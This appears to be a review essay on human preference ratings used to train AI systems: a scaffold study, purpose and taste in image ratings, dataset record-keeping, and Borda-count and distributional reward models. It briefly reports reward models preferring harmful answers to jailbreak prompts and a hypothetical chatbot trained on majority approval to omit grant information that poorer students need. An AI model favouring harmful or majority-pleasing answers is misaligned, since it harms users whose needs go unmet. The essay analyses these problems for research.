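A sincere and stable rating can still mislead a developer if it measures the wrong thing. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested a writing assistant that made people plan before it produced a draft. The Microsoft researchers had 297 people in the US each write two workplace briefs with GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid working.

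For the first brief, 153 people used a version with planning panels, which had questions about who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how to divide up the task. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window beside their document. Everyone used the ordinary version for the second brief. A language model scored each brief from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, such as argument quality and feasibility.

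The first briefs written with the panels scored 0.09 points higher on average, after adjustment for differences between the groups. But the people who used the panels rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and found the work more demanding. On the second brief, they still scored 0.07 points higher, and the difference in effort had mostly disappeared.

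The language model's scores showed only a small gain in quality, and they agreed only moderately with those of human raters. Kewenig and colleagues had people rate 117 of the briefs, and in the 107 used for comparison, the human raters found a larger gain of 0.44 points. But the human raters saw the original formatting, while the language model scored versions without it. Briefs written with the panels had more headings, which may have made them look better organised. The researchers also had not registered their analysis in advance. The size of the gain is therefore less certain than its direction.

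Helpfulness ratings differed more clearly between the two groups than random ratings would have, so the lower ratings do not show that people had no preference. Participants knew how much effort the assistant had required but not how their brief would score, and nobody tried both versions on the same task. Participants who used the panels spent about 28 minutes on the first brief, and the others spent 16. If "helpful" meant getting a paid task done quickly, the panel users' lower rating was reasonable.

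But if the developer wanted better briefs, training on these ratings would favour removing the panels. Typical preference datasets have the same weakness, because people rate an answer before they know whether it was useful. Kewenig and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Students in active classes learned more but thought they had learned less, and experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

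Approval and quality do not always diverge measurably. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their writing after feedback from assistants with different personalities. Their work improved by 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5 with a strongly sycophantic assistant and by 0.34 with an objective one, but the final quality did not differ significantly between the personalities. A developer therefore can't assume that an assistant people like less improves their work more. Kewenig and colleagues' participants might have given the assistant the same ratings the next day, and someone would still have had to score the briefs to find out that the panels helped.

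## Whether purpose, taste or chance explains the differences

Researchers can test whether purpose matters by asking people to judge the same images for different uses. If purpose matters, people judging for the same use should agree more than people judging for different uses.

*Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction with three uses for generated images. The results suggest that purpose matters. Taste and chance together probably matter more, but the experiment can't separate taste from chance.

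### Three purposes for the same images

The researchers, most of them at Google, recruited nine raters from an internal crowdsourcing platform and randomly divided them into three groups of three. They took their prompts from PartiPrompts, a public collection of more than 1,600 image descriptions on subjects from animals and food to abstract ideas. Some prompts differ only in a detail, such as whether a giant cobra is made from corn, sushi, pancake or salad, so they kept one from each such set, which left 1,338 prompts.

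A diffusion model similar to DALL-E and Stable Diffusion produced four images for each prompt. Raters saw the four images together and scored how well they suited one of three purposes, from 1 (very poorly) to 4 (very well): an illustration for a presentation, a background for their phone, or a graphic for their t-shirt. They also gave a reason for the score, and could tick a box if the prompt made no sense for that purpose. Each rater probably gave one score to each set of four. Dutta and colleagues sometimes describe the score as applying to an image and sometimes to a prompt, but they report that each rater labelled 1,338 images, which is the number of prompts.

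Every rater scored every prompt once, for the purpose shown here.

| | Prompts 1–446 | Prompts 447–892 | Prompts 893–1,338 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Presentation | Phone background | T-shirt |
| Second group | Phone background | T-shirt | Presentation |
| Third group | T-shirt | Presentation | Phone background |

The first group started with the left column, the second with the middle one and the third with the right one, so each purpose came first for one group, second for another and last for the third. This was a sensible precaution because the task took each rater three to four days, and people may score differently when tired.

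For the prompt "a hedgehog", the three people judging for a phone background gave scores of 1, 3 and 2, an average of 2. The three judging for a presentation gave 3, 2 and 4, an average of 3, and the three judging for a t-shirt gave 4, 3 and 3, an average of 3.33. The hedgehog seems to have suited a t-shirt better than a phone background.

### The adapted alpha

To measure agreement within a purpose, Dutta and colleagues compared each rater's score with the average of the other two. For the hedgehog as a phone background, they compared 1 with 2.5, 3 with 1.5, and 2 with 2. They did the same for every prompt, calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each of the three comparisons, and averaged the three alphas.

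To measure agreement between two purposes, they averaged the three scores for each purpose and calculated alpha between the averages. For example, the hedgehog's average of 2 for the phone background is paired with its average of 3.33 for the t-shirt.

| Within one purpose | Alpha | Between two purposes | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone background | 0.347 | T-shirt and phone background | 0.293 |
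| Presentation | 0.436 | Phone background and presentation | 0.302 |
| T-shirt | 0.447 | Presentation and t-shirt | 0.458 |

Dutta and colleagues conclude that judging phone backgrounds is the most subjective of the three tasks and judging t-shirts the least. One passage in their paper reverses the results, giving phone backgrounds the highest agreement and t-shirts the lowest, and it also reverses the results for the pairs. This is probably a slip, since it contradicts both the tables and the conclusion.

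All six values fall below 0.667, the cutoff below which social scientists usually discard data. But in *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) call fixed thresholds unreasonable for crowdsourced ratings on subjective topics. They report that agreement is typically between 0.3 and 0.5 when people rate their satisfaction or preferences, so the level of disagreement among the nine raters was not unusual.

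The value for presentations and t-shirts, 0.458, is puzzling because it is higher than any of the values within a purpose. If people really agreed more when judging for different purposes, the experiment would be evidence against the importance of purpose.

The two halves of the table compare different kinds of average, though, and averages agree more than single ratings do. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, showed how large this effect can be by twice repeating an older study in which people rated how similar two words are in meaning. When they compared one rating per word pair from each repetition, alpha was 0.574. When they compared averages of 13 ratings, it was 0.940. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the increase. If r is the agreement between single ratings, the agreement between averages of k ratings is

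k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r).

Dutta and colleagues compared one rating with an average of two within a purpose, but compared averages of three between purposes. Averages of three contain less random error, so if purpose made no difference, the values between purposes should have been clearly higher than those within a purpose.

A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, makes the two halves comparable. It assumes that alpha treats the scores as numbers and that all raters' scores have the same mean and spread. The agreement between one rating and an average of two others is then 4r / (3 + r), where r is the correlation between two individual raters. For t-shirts, the reported 0.447 gives r = 0.38. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average scores of two separate groups of three raters, all judging for t-shirts, should correlate at 3 × 0.38 / (1 + 2 × 0.38), or about 0.65.

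| Purpose | Reported alpha | Implied agreement between two raters | Expected agreement between two groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone background | 0.347 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Presentation | 0.436 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| T-shirt | 0.447 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

The reported values between purposes (0.293, 0.302 and 0.458) are all well below the expected values in the last column. After this correction, groups agreed less when they had different purposes in mind, even for presentations and t-shirts.

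Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo recommend a similar correction for comparing any two versions of a rating task. They pair single ratings from one version with single ratings from the other, measure the agreement, and divide it by the geometric mean of the agreement within each version:

similarity = agreement between versions / √(agreement within the first × agreement within the second).

A result of 1 means that, without random error, the two versions would give the same average scores. Under the assumptions above, the result is about 0.7 for presentations and t-shirts and about 0.5 for each pair that includes phone backgrounds. An image's score as a t-shirt graphic would therefore predict its score in a presentation fairly well, but its score as a phone background poorly.

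### Other explanations for the gap

A single prompt is weak evidence that purpose explains the difference in ratings, because a different group judged each purpose. The three people who judged the hedgehog as a phone background may like hedgehogs less than the others do. If the six phone and t-shirt scores were assigned to the two purposes at random, 6 of the 20 possible splits would give a gap at least as large as the real one.

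Using many prompts doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose one group happens to score everything half a point higher than the other two. Dutta and colleagues compare the group's members only with each other when measuring agreement within a purpose, so the group's prompts look better than the rest and all three members appear to agree about this. When measuring agreement between purposes, they compare the group's high scores with another group's lower scores for the same images, which looks like disagreement. Agreement would therefore be higher within purposes than between them even if purpose had no effect. A group of three might also happen to share a taste, such as a liking for cartoons.

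Random assignment protects against systematic differences between the groups, but with only three people in each, large differences can easily arise by chance. Anyone with the individual scores could remove the differences in leniency by subtracting each rater's average from their scores. Removing an accidental difference in taste would require more raters, or the same raters judging for every purpose.

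The finding that people agree less about phone backgrounds is better supported, because all nine raters judged a third of the prompts for that purpose. With about 1,300 prompts, the choice of prompts alone would shift each alpha by roughly 0.02. The gap of about 0.1 between phone backgrounds and t-shirts is much larger, while the gap of 0.011 between t-shirts and presentations is too small to distinguish from chance. Dutta and colleagues write that purpose "significantly affects" ratings, but they report no significance test. A different group of nine raters might also agree more or less about phone backgrounds.

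The box for prompts that made no sense could also have affected the result. Dutta and colleagues left these answers out of the analysis and don't report how many there were. If three raters all tick the box when asked about a crowded diagram as a phone background, they agree completely, but the calculation leaves out the prompt. If raters ticked it more often for phone backgrounds, the remaining prompts would have differed less in suitability, which would lower alpha. Similarly, Hönekopp found that private taste accounts for more of the variation when the faces are similar in attractiveness.

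The experiment also never had raters score the images without a stated purpose, as Dutta and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore can't show whether stating a purpose makes people agree more, which Malaviya and colleagues tested for chatbot answers.

### The reasons raters gave

Dutta and colleagues sorted the raters' written reasons into three themes. The first was the quality of the image, such as its clarity, colours and composition. The second was how well the image matched the prompt, and the third was whether a particular object or piece of text was present and legible.

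Raters disagreed about an image for the prompt "a t-shirt with Carpe Diem written on it", which they judged as a t-shirt graphic. One gave it a 2 because it was distorted, another gave it a 3 because it matched the prompt, and a third gave it a 1 because the words were missing.

These three people had the same stated purpose, so it can't explain why their scores differ. The second and third seem to disagree about whether the words were there, which looks more like an error than a difference in taste. But the raters saw four images and may have been looking at different ones. They may also have interpreted the purpose differently, since printing a picture of a t-shirt on a t-shirt is unusual.

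None of the themes is a criterion for a particular purpose, such as whether a phone background leaves room for the icons. They closely resemble the criteria that other researchers give to raters who have no purpose. In *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), raters compared pairs of images by "personal preference", and those who were unsure how to form one could use image quality, consistency with the text, and aesthetics. Dutta and colleagues' raters may therefore have often judged general quality, even though they were told to judge only suitability. If so, the experiment could have underestimated how much purpose affects people who really are choosing a phone background.

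### Related experiments

There appears to be no published replication of the three-purpose experiment. Two related studies, one on text and one on art, provide some evidence instead.

In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), evaluators saw a communicative goal and chose between an utterance written for that goal and one written for a different goal. They chose the matching utterance 65.9% of the time when people had written the utterances and 75.0% of the time when a language model had, compared with a baseline of 50%. The stated goal clearly influenced their choices, but they still chose the other utterance in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. The writer may have failed to achieve the goal, or the other utterance may have been better for reasons unrelated to it.

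*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* describes an experiment that varied the question raters were asked rather than the intended use. In it, 95 women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces. About half rated them by their own taste, and the others rated how much people in general would like them. For faces, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98, so changing the question hardly affected which faces were rated highest. For artworks, the correlation was only 0.64.

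Different people answered the two questions, as in Dutta and colleagues' experiment. But each average combined almost 50 people's ratings, and the averages for artworks had a reliability of 0.92. If the question had made no difference, the two groups' averages should have correlated at about 0.92. Differences between the people in the two groups are therefore unlikely to explain the correlation of only 0.64. So a researcher can compare purposes using separate groups if the groups are much larger than three.

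### The same people, purposes and outputs, twice

Comparing large, separate groups of raters can show that purpose matters, but it can't distinguish taste from chance. That requires a crossed design, in which every rater judges every output for every purpose on at least two occasions.

Suppose a researcher runs such a study on the lake pictures and subtracts each rater's average score to remove differences in leniency. With invented numbers, the remaining variation in the scores splits as follows.

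| Source of variation | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Some pictures are better for everyone and for every purpose | 0.40 |
| Output by purpose | Everyone finds some pictures better for a wall than for a phone | 0.20 |
| Output by rater | A person has a lasting liking for some pictures, whatever the purpose | 0.25 |
| Occasion | The score changes when the researcher asks again | 0.15 |

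Because the shares add up to 1, the expected correlation between two sets of scores is the sum of the shares they have in common. Two raters with the same purpose have the first two sources in common, so their scores correlate at 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. If their purposes differ, they have only the first in common, and the correlation falls to 0.40. When one rater repeats the task for the same purpose, the two sets of scores have every source in common except the occasion.

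| | Same purpose | Different purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| One rater, asked on two occasions | 0.85 | 0.65 |

A real researcher would calculate the shares from the four correlations. The correlation between two raters with different purposes is 0.40, which is the share for output. If the two raters have the same purpose, the correlation rises to 0.60, so the share for purpose is 0.20. If the same person rates for two different purposes, the correlation is 0.65, which is 0.25 above the first correlation, so the share for taste is 0.25. If the same person rates twice for the same purpose, the correlation is 0.85, and the remaining 0.15 is the share for occasion.

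The 0.85 is also a check, because it should equal 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.25. If the researcher found 0.90 instead, the extra 0.05 would reflect personal preferences that vary with purpose. For example, one person may want a busy picture on their phone and a plain one on the wall, while someone else wants the opposite. Such a preference depends on both purpose and taste, so assigning it to either alone would be misleading.

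An ordinary dataset provides much less information. If it states one purpose and has no repeat ratings, it gives only the 0.60 correlation. If it states no purpose and each rater assumes one of three purposes at random, two raters will assume the same one a third of the time, so their scores will correlate at about 0.40 + 0.20 / 3, or 0.47. A developer could then tell that more than half the variation is not shared, but not what causes it.

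The shares also correspond roughly to the four views. A large share for output, with most of the rest due to occasion, would support the single standard. A large share for purpose would support the second view, a large share for taste the third, and a large share for occasion the view that many people have no settled preference. The correspondence is only rough because a mistake that all raters make would count towards the output.

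The same arithmetic gives a rough split for the three-purpose experiment. Averaged over the purposes, the implied correlation between two raters is about 0.34 when they share a purpose and 0.20 when they don't. This means the output accounts for about 20% of the variation in ratings, and purpose, possibly mixed with differences between the groups, accounts for about 14%. The other 66% would be taste, leniency, chance and error. That share can't be divided further because nobody in Dutta and colleagues' experiment scored the same images twice.

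*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* shows that repeated ratings can divide it. The participants rated everything again a week later. Among those who rated by their own taste, variation in the scores split like this:

| Source of variation | Abstract artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| The artwork or face | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| A rater's lasting taste for it | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| A rater's leniency | 13.2% | 9.9% |
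| Differences between sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Remaining error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

If we ignore leniency, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.19 between two people's ratings of the artworks and about 0.73 between one person's two sets of ratings. The actual averages were 0.19 to 0.21 and 0.71, though these also include the people who rated by others' taste. Most of the disagreement about abstract art therefore came from lasting taste. If the same were true of generated images, much of the unexplained 66% would be taste. But generated images may differ, since PartiPrompts includes many ordinary objects.

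Statisticians call this approach generalizability theory. According to *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory*, someone first decides which observations would be acceptable substitutes for the one at hand, and a single analysis then estimates several sources of variation. The developer of a phone wallpaper app wouldn't accept a t-shirt score in place of a phone score, so for that developer, variation due to purpose is part of what the ratings should measure. A developer who needs one general quality score might accept either and treat the same variation as error. The analysis can estimate how much variation comes from each source, but the developer has to decide which sources matter.

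A crossed study need not be large. The nine raters in the three-purpose experiment gave up to 12,042 scores (9 × 1,338). With 12,000 scores, a researcher could have 20 people each rate 100 outputs for three purposes on two occasions. Adding a condition with no stated purpose would raise the total to 16,000 scores and show whether naming a purpose improves agreement, and which of the three purposes people's default judgments resemble most.

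A weakness of the crossed design is that people see each image at least six times, whereas Dutta and colleagues' raters never saw the same prompt twice. People may remember an earlier score and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Or they may notice that only the purpose has changed and exaggerate the difference because the researcher seems to expect one. Mixing the order and putting the purposes in separate sessions would help with both problems. The results would also apply only to images, purposes and people like those in the study.

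### What a dataset has to record

To fill in the table of four correlations, a researcher has to know which scores share a purpose and which share a rater. A dataset therefore needs to keep the individual ratings as well as any average, and record each rating's purpose and an identifier for the rater, which can be a code instead of a name.

The record should show whether the developer assigned the purpose or the rater brought it to the task. For example, "phone background, assigned" would mean that the rater imagined wanting a background, and "phone background, stated by user" that the user did want one. If the user gave no purpose, the field should be marked "not stated", because a guess added later would look the same as a real answer.

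Separating taste from chance requires having the same raters judge the same outputs more than once. A developer can do this with a small, randomly chosen part of a dataset, provided it includes difficult cases. If the developer repeated only easy comparisons, the raters would look more consistent than they are on the rest. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* reports that near-ties add noise when researchers test predictions of a person's taste.

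Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* scored the similarity of pairs of answers on a five-point scale. When they saw pairs again in reverse order, their second ratings never differed from the first by more than one point. The researchers also included pairs of identical answers to check that raters could recognise them. In a task where people choose the better answer, reversing the order would also show whether someone always picks the first one. Each repeated rating should therefore be stored with its date and the order in which the outputs appeared.

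The record should include the exact instructions given to raters, because they partly determine what a rating means. The raters in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation* first had to compare 30 pairs to form a stable standard, then work through 400 pairs. Someone who knows this can interpret consistent answers more cautiously, since the practice may have created some of the consistency. If a developer changes the guidelines during a project, the record should also give the version number that applied to each rating.

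Finally, a dataset should record when a rater declines to answer, and why. "This image makes no sense as a phone background" is a judgment about purpose. A rater who says "I have no preference" might otherwise have given an answer without holding a real opinion (a non-attitude). If the developer deletes these responses or forces a choice, other researchers can't tell whether a rater declined a task or never saw it.

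A complete entry might read: image Y, phone background (assigned), rater 17, score 4, second session, instructions version 3.

The extra fields also help a developer choose a remedy. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of ratings and other labels and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on such projects. They distinguish five sources of trouble:

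- error, where the rater doesn't follow the instructions;
- ambiguity, where the instructions contain too little information;
- impossibility, where the item itself contains too little information;
- subjectivity, where the answer depends on the rater's values or opinions;
- identity, where the wrong kind of rater answers, such as an AI model in a survey of human preferences.

An unstated purpose makes a rating task ambiguous. The remedy is to state the purpose, and retraining the raters would not help. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers. If the instructions caused the disagreement, the managers punished workers for a fault in the task and did not fix it.

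### What datasets and developers disclose

Some datasets already have parts of this record. PRISM has rater codes, and HelpSteer2 now has individual scores. Dutta and colleagues assigned purposes and let raters decline, though they left those cases out of their analysis. None of these combines a stated purpose with planned repeats.

The rarest evidence is repeat ratings from the same person. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers (0.07%) in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, reported whether the same person gave the same answer twice. One researcher they interviewed said of checking a rater against their own earlier work, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Another called it "low-hanging fruit" for judging a rater's quality. Researchers also have no agreed standard for how long to wait between the two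 ratings.

Measuring agreement between different raters is much more common, partly because reviewers expect it. Several of the interviewed researchers knew that high agreement doesn't make a label correct, but felt they needed it for others to accept their data. Some also believed that items in their data were ambiguous, but gave each one a single label because the next stage of the project required it.

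Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds or training after 2022. The developers may keep much more information about ratings than they publish. For instance, it is unclear from press reports on Project Lily whether OpenAI keeps the contractors' summaries of what users wanted. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the disagreement in commercial training data developers can explain.

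### Costs in money and privacy

Repeating ratings takes time and money (*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, 2020), and tired or bored raters may relax their standards the second time.

Based on published wages and working times, raters' wages for the 12,000-score study would come to between about $2,000 and $6,000, excluding recruitment and platform costs. Dutta and colleagues' raters took three to four days to score 1,338 prompts and explain their scores, or about 65 to 86 seconds per prompt if they worked eight hours a day. At this speed, 12,000 scores would take roughly 215 to 290 hours. Wong and Paritosh paid their raters an average of $9.50 an hour, and Wong and colleagues paid between $12 and $20 in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

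A developer wouldn't need to repeat every comparison in a large training set. Repeating 5% of 30,000 comparisons means 1,500 more judgments. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars each, these would cost $1,500 to $15,000, compared with $30,000 to $300,000 for the original set. Recording the purpose, the instructions and a rater code takes little effort if the developer plans for it at the start. Adding them later may be impossible, because raters will have forgotten what they had in mind.

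The privacy risk is harder to quantify. A code hides a rater's name but links all of that person's answers. If the dataset also gives their age, country and occupation, an acquaintance might recognise them and learn what they think about religion or abortion. Ratings of lake pictures reveal much less. A stated purpose can be sensitive too, since a user who asks for a few words about their father may be writing a eulogy.

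Developers can use broad age bands, give raters new codes in each dataset, and leave out background details they don't need. They could also keep the linked ratings private and publish only the four correlations for each type of task. This would protect raters better and still show how much people disagree because of purpose, taste or chance, but other researchers would have to trust the developer's calculations.

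## What a single reward score loses, and what can replace it

A developer can fit a reward model to an ordinary preference dataset even if it records neither purposes nor raters. The model gives each output one score, so fitting it has to settle every disagreement between raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when hidden context like this affects the ratings, the standard method ranks outputs by how often they win comparisons, which can differ from how much they benefit people.

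### Frequent wins and large benefits

Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of the students who rate it come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their ratings teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most students slightly but greatly harms those who need the money.

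Invented numbers show the size of the problem. Answer A leaves the grant out and answer B explains it. For 60% of ratings, A is worth 3 to the student and B is worth 0. For the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. By the Bradley–Terry formula, students in the larger group pick A about 95% of the time and those in the smaller group almost never do, so

P(A preferred to B) = 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.57.

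B has the higher average benefit, at 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 compared with 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for A. But the fitted reward is about 0.3 higher for A, because A wins more comparisons. If the chatbot starts out giving both answers equally often, strong training (β = 5 in the earlier formula) makes A about four times as likely as B.

Comparing averages assumes that a benefit of 10 to one student and a benefit of 3 to another are on the same scale. That assumption is a judgment about people's interests, and we can't derive it from any set of preference comparisons.

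### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with more than two outputs, the fitted reward ranks them in the same order as their Borda counts. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each output by its average chance of beating the others.

The proof uses the fact that, when the loss is at its minimum, the reward model predicts the number of wins each output actually had, apart from a correction for a small penalty on large scores. Suppose B had a higher Borda count than A but no higher reward. The model would then predict no more wins for B than for A, although B had more, so the loss could not be at its minimum.

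The Borda count can favour an output that loses head-to-head. Suppose the developer adds answer C, a badly written version of B. The 60% now rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. For simplicity, assume everyone follows their ranking without error.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
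| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted reward model would predict that B beats A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. B is the better answer on average here, but it wins only because of the answers it was compared with. Comparing A and B with a badly written version of A would instead have widened A's lead.

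If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls to 40% and A wins again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

The theorem assumes a finite set of outputs, unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give each output any score. Real training departs from all of these assumptions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has separate candidates, while a language model has a vast number of possible outputs, many of them related. It also notes that the model changes as developers collect more data. The theorem is best read as describing what the standard method tends towards.

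### When the ranking is still right

Hidden context doesn't distort the ranking if it acts like ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when the variation around each output's average is independent, has the same distribution for every output, and meets a mild condition on its shape. Careless clicks may come close to meeting these conditions, but purpose and taste often don't, because they raise the benefit of one output and lower that of another.

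Outputs that divide people can get a low reward even when their average value is high. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each output is a number between 0 and 1. Outputs below 0.8 are worth their own number to everyone. Those above are worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability. An output of 0.9 has an average value of 0.9 but wins only about half its comparisons, while an output of 0.7 wins about 80%. The fitted rewards closely followed these win rates rather than the average values.

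More comparisons would not solve the problem. If B were worth 1 instead of 10 to the smaller group, and students always chose the answer worth more to them, the records would be identical, with A winning 60%. But B's average benefit is 4.0 in one case and 0.4 in the other, so no method could rank the answers correctly in both cases from those records. If students choose with some randomness, we can infer a little about how strong their preferences are, but not much once a preference is strong. A student for whom B is worth 6 more would pick A about once in 400 comparisons, and one for whom it is worth 10 more, about once in 22,000.

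Asking people to score each output can recover its average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting one reward to people's actual benefits by least squares gives this average. But scores measure those benefits imperfectly, since a five-point scale cuts off extreme values and lenient raters use it differently from strict ones.

The average isn't always better either. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count in effect replaces an output's benefit to each person with that person's ranking of it, so someone who claims that an answer is worth 1,000 gains no extra influence.

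### A range of rewards for each output

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, needs no information beyond the ordinary comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a distribution of possible rewards. In one version it returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted chance that A wins is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

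where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developer adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An output that often beats excellent outputs and also often loses to poor ones gets a large σ. Another version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced rewards, which can show two separate camps.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The combined dataset hides which question the rater was answering. They calculated the share of the variation in reward that the outputs themselves explain:

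r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within an output).

With the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower value for the combined data showed that information was missing, even though the model had no input identifying what it was.

A developer can also use the reward distribution to avoid outputs that some people would find very bad. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean reward of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while a safe answer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A developer who ranks outputs by their first-percentile reward would choose the safe answer despite its lower mean, because its first percentile is about 0.3, compared with about −0.3 for the harmful answer.

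Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data and scoring rule | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
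| Combined, mean and deviation, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Combined, separate reward levels, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring rule. When the researchers ranked answers by the mean of the distribution instead, the two versions preferred the harmful answer more often (30.5% and 32.1%) than the single-score model did. The figures come from reward models choosing between given answers, so they don't measure how often a chatbot trained on those rewards would comply with a jailbreak.

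In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on disagreements between real raters. This is the analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 that Xu and colleagues cite. After setting aside cases with only ties and slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

When raters are divided, a reward model should give the two outputs similar scores, or at least show less confidence. The standard models did not reliably do so. One trained on merged HelpSteer2 scores rated the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, and still 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite answers.

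Zhang and colleagues then measured how well each model could pick out the divisive pairs, using the chance that it ranks a random divisive pair above a random pair that raters agreed on. Guessing gives 0.5. Single-score models got between 0.40 and 0.49, even when the researchers trained them on every rater's answer instead of the majority's. Keeping the individual ratings did not help when the model still returned only one score.

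Distributional models did better, though they were far from reliable. Siththaranjan and colleagues' training method scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it predicted raters' choices only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 66% and 68% for a standard model trained on merged labels. Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on all individual ratings, including ties and strengths of preference, and by accounting for how people tend to judge similar answers similarly. Their version matched the standard model's accuracy and scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the full spread of five-point scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy. Developers need several ratings per pair to train these versions, but can then use them to flag new pairs without collecting ratings for them.

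A distribution of ratings can reflect any source of variation, but it doesn't show which one. If image Y has a wide distribution, the raters may have had different purposes or tastes, or may have answered inconsistently. The developer learns that the ratings vary, but not whether a particular user would prefer Y to image Z.

### A reward for each purpose

If purpose causes the split in ratings, the developer can include the purpose in the reward model's input. Pitis and colleagues propose a reward model that takes the context as an extra input and scores each output for that context. The developer can ask the user for the context or have a model infer it.

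For the college chatbot, the useful context is whether the student might qualify for the grant. Giving every student B yields an average benefit of 4.0, while giving B to those who qualify and A to the rest yields 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8. The chatbot could guess who qualifies, though asking the student would be safer. If it guesses and is equally often wrong about both groups, the tailored answers are still better on average as long as it is wrong less than about 31% of the time.

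The training data must record the purpose of each comparison and include cases where different purposes favour different outputs, such as Pitis and colleagues' reversed pairs. Otherwise the model can do well without using the purpose. This approach still gives an output the same score for everyone with the same stated purpose, so it can't represent differences in taste unless the context also describes the person.

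### A reward for each rater

A rater-conditioned reward model takes some of a person's earlier judgments as well as the prompt and output, and returns a score for that person. A simple version is

reward for this person = shared reward + personal weight × vividness of the picture.

Suppose picture Z has a shared reward 1 point higher than picture Y's and is 3 points more vivid. For someone whose personal weight on vividness is −0.5, Z's total reward minus Y's is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the model recommends Y. The model can estimate this weight from the person's earlier choices between vivid and plain pictures, even if they haven't rated Y or Z.

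*Variational preference learning* does this without the developer having to name features such as vividness. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), one model summarises a person's earlier choices as a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as input. The first model estimates a range for each number, and this range can stay wide when the choices reveal little about the person.

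The data must show which ratings came from the same person and include enough of them to reveal a pattern. Pitis and colleagues report that a model could infer a useful profile from 16 to 32 choices. But in PRISM-X, which involved real people, adapting a model to each person's own ratings improved it only slightly. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on personalised reward models relied on simulated disagreements, which follow rules that researchers chose and are probably easier to learn than real tastes.

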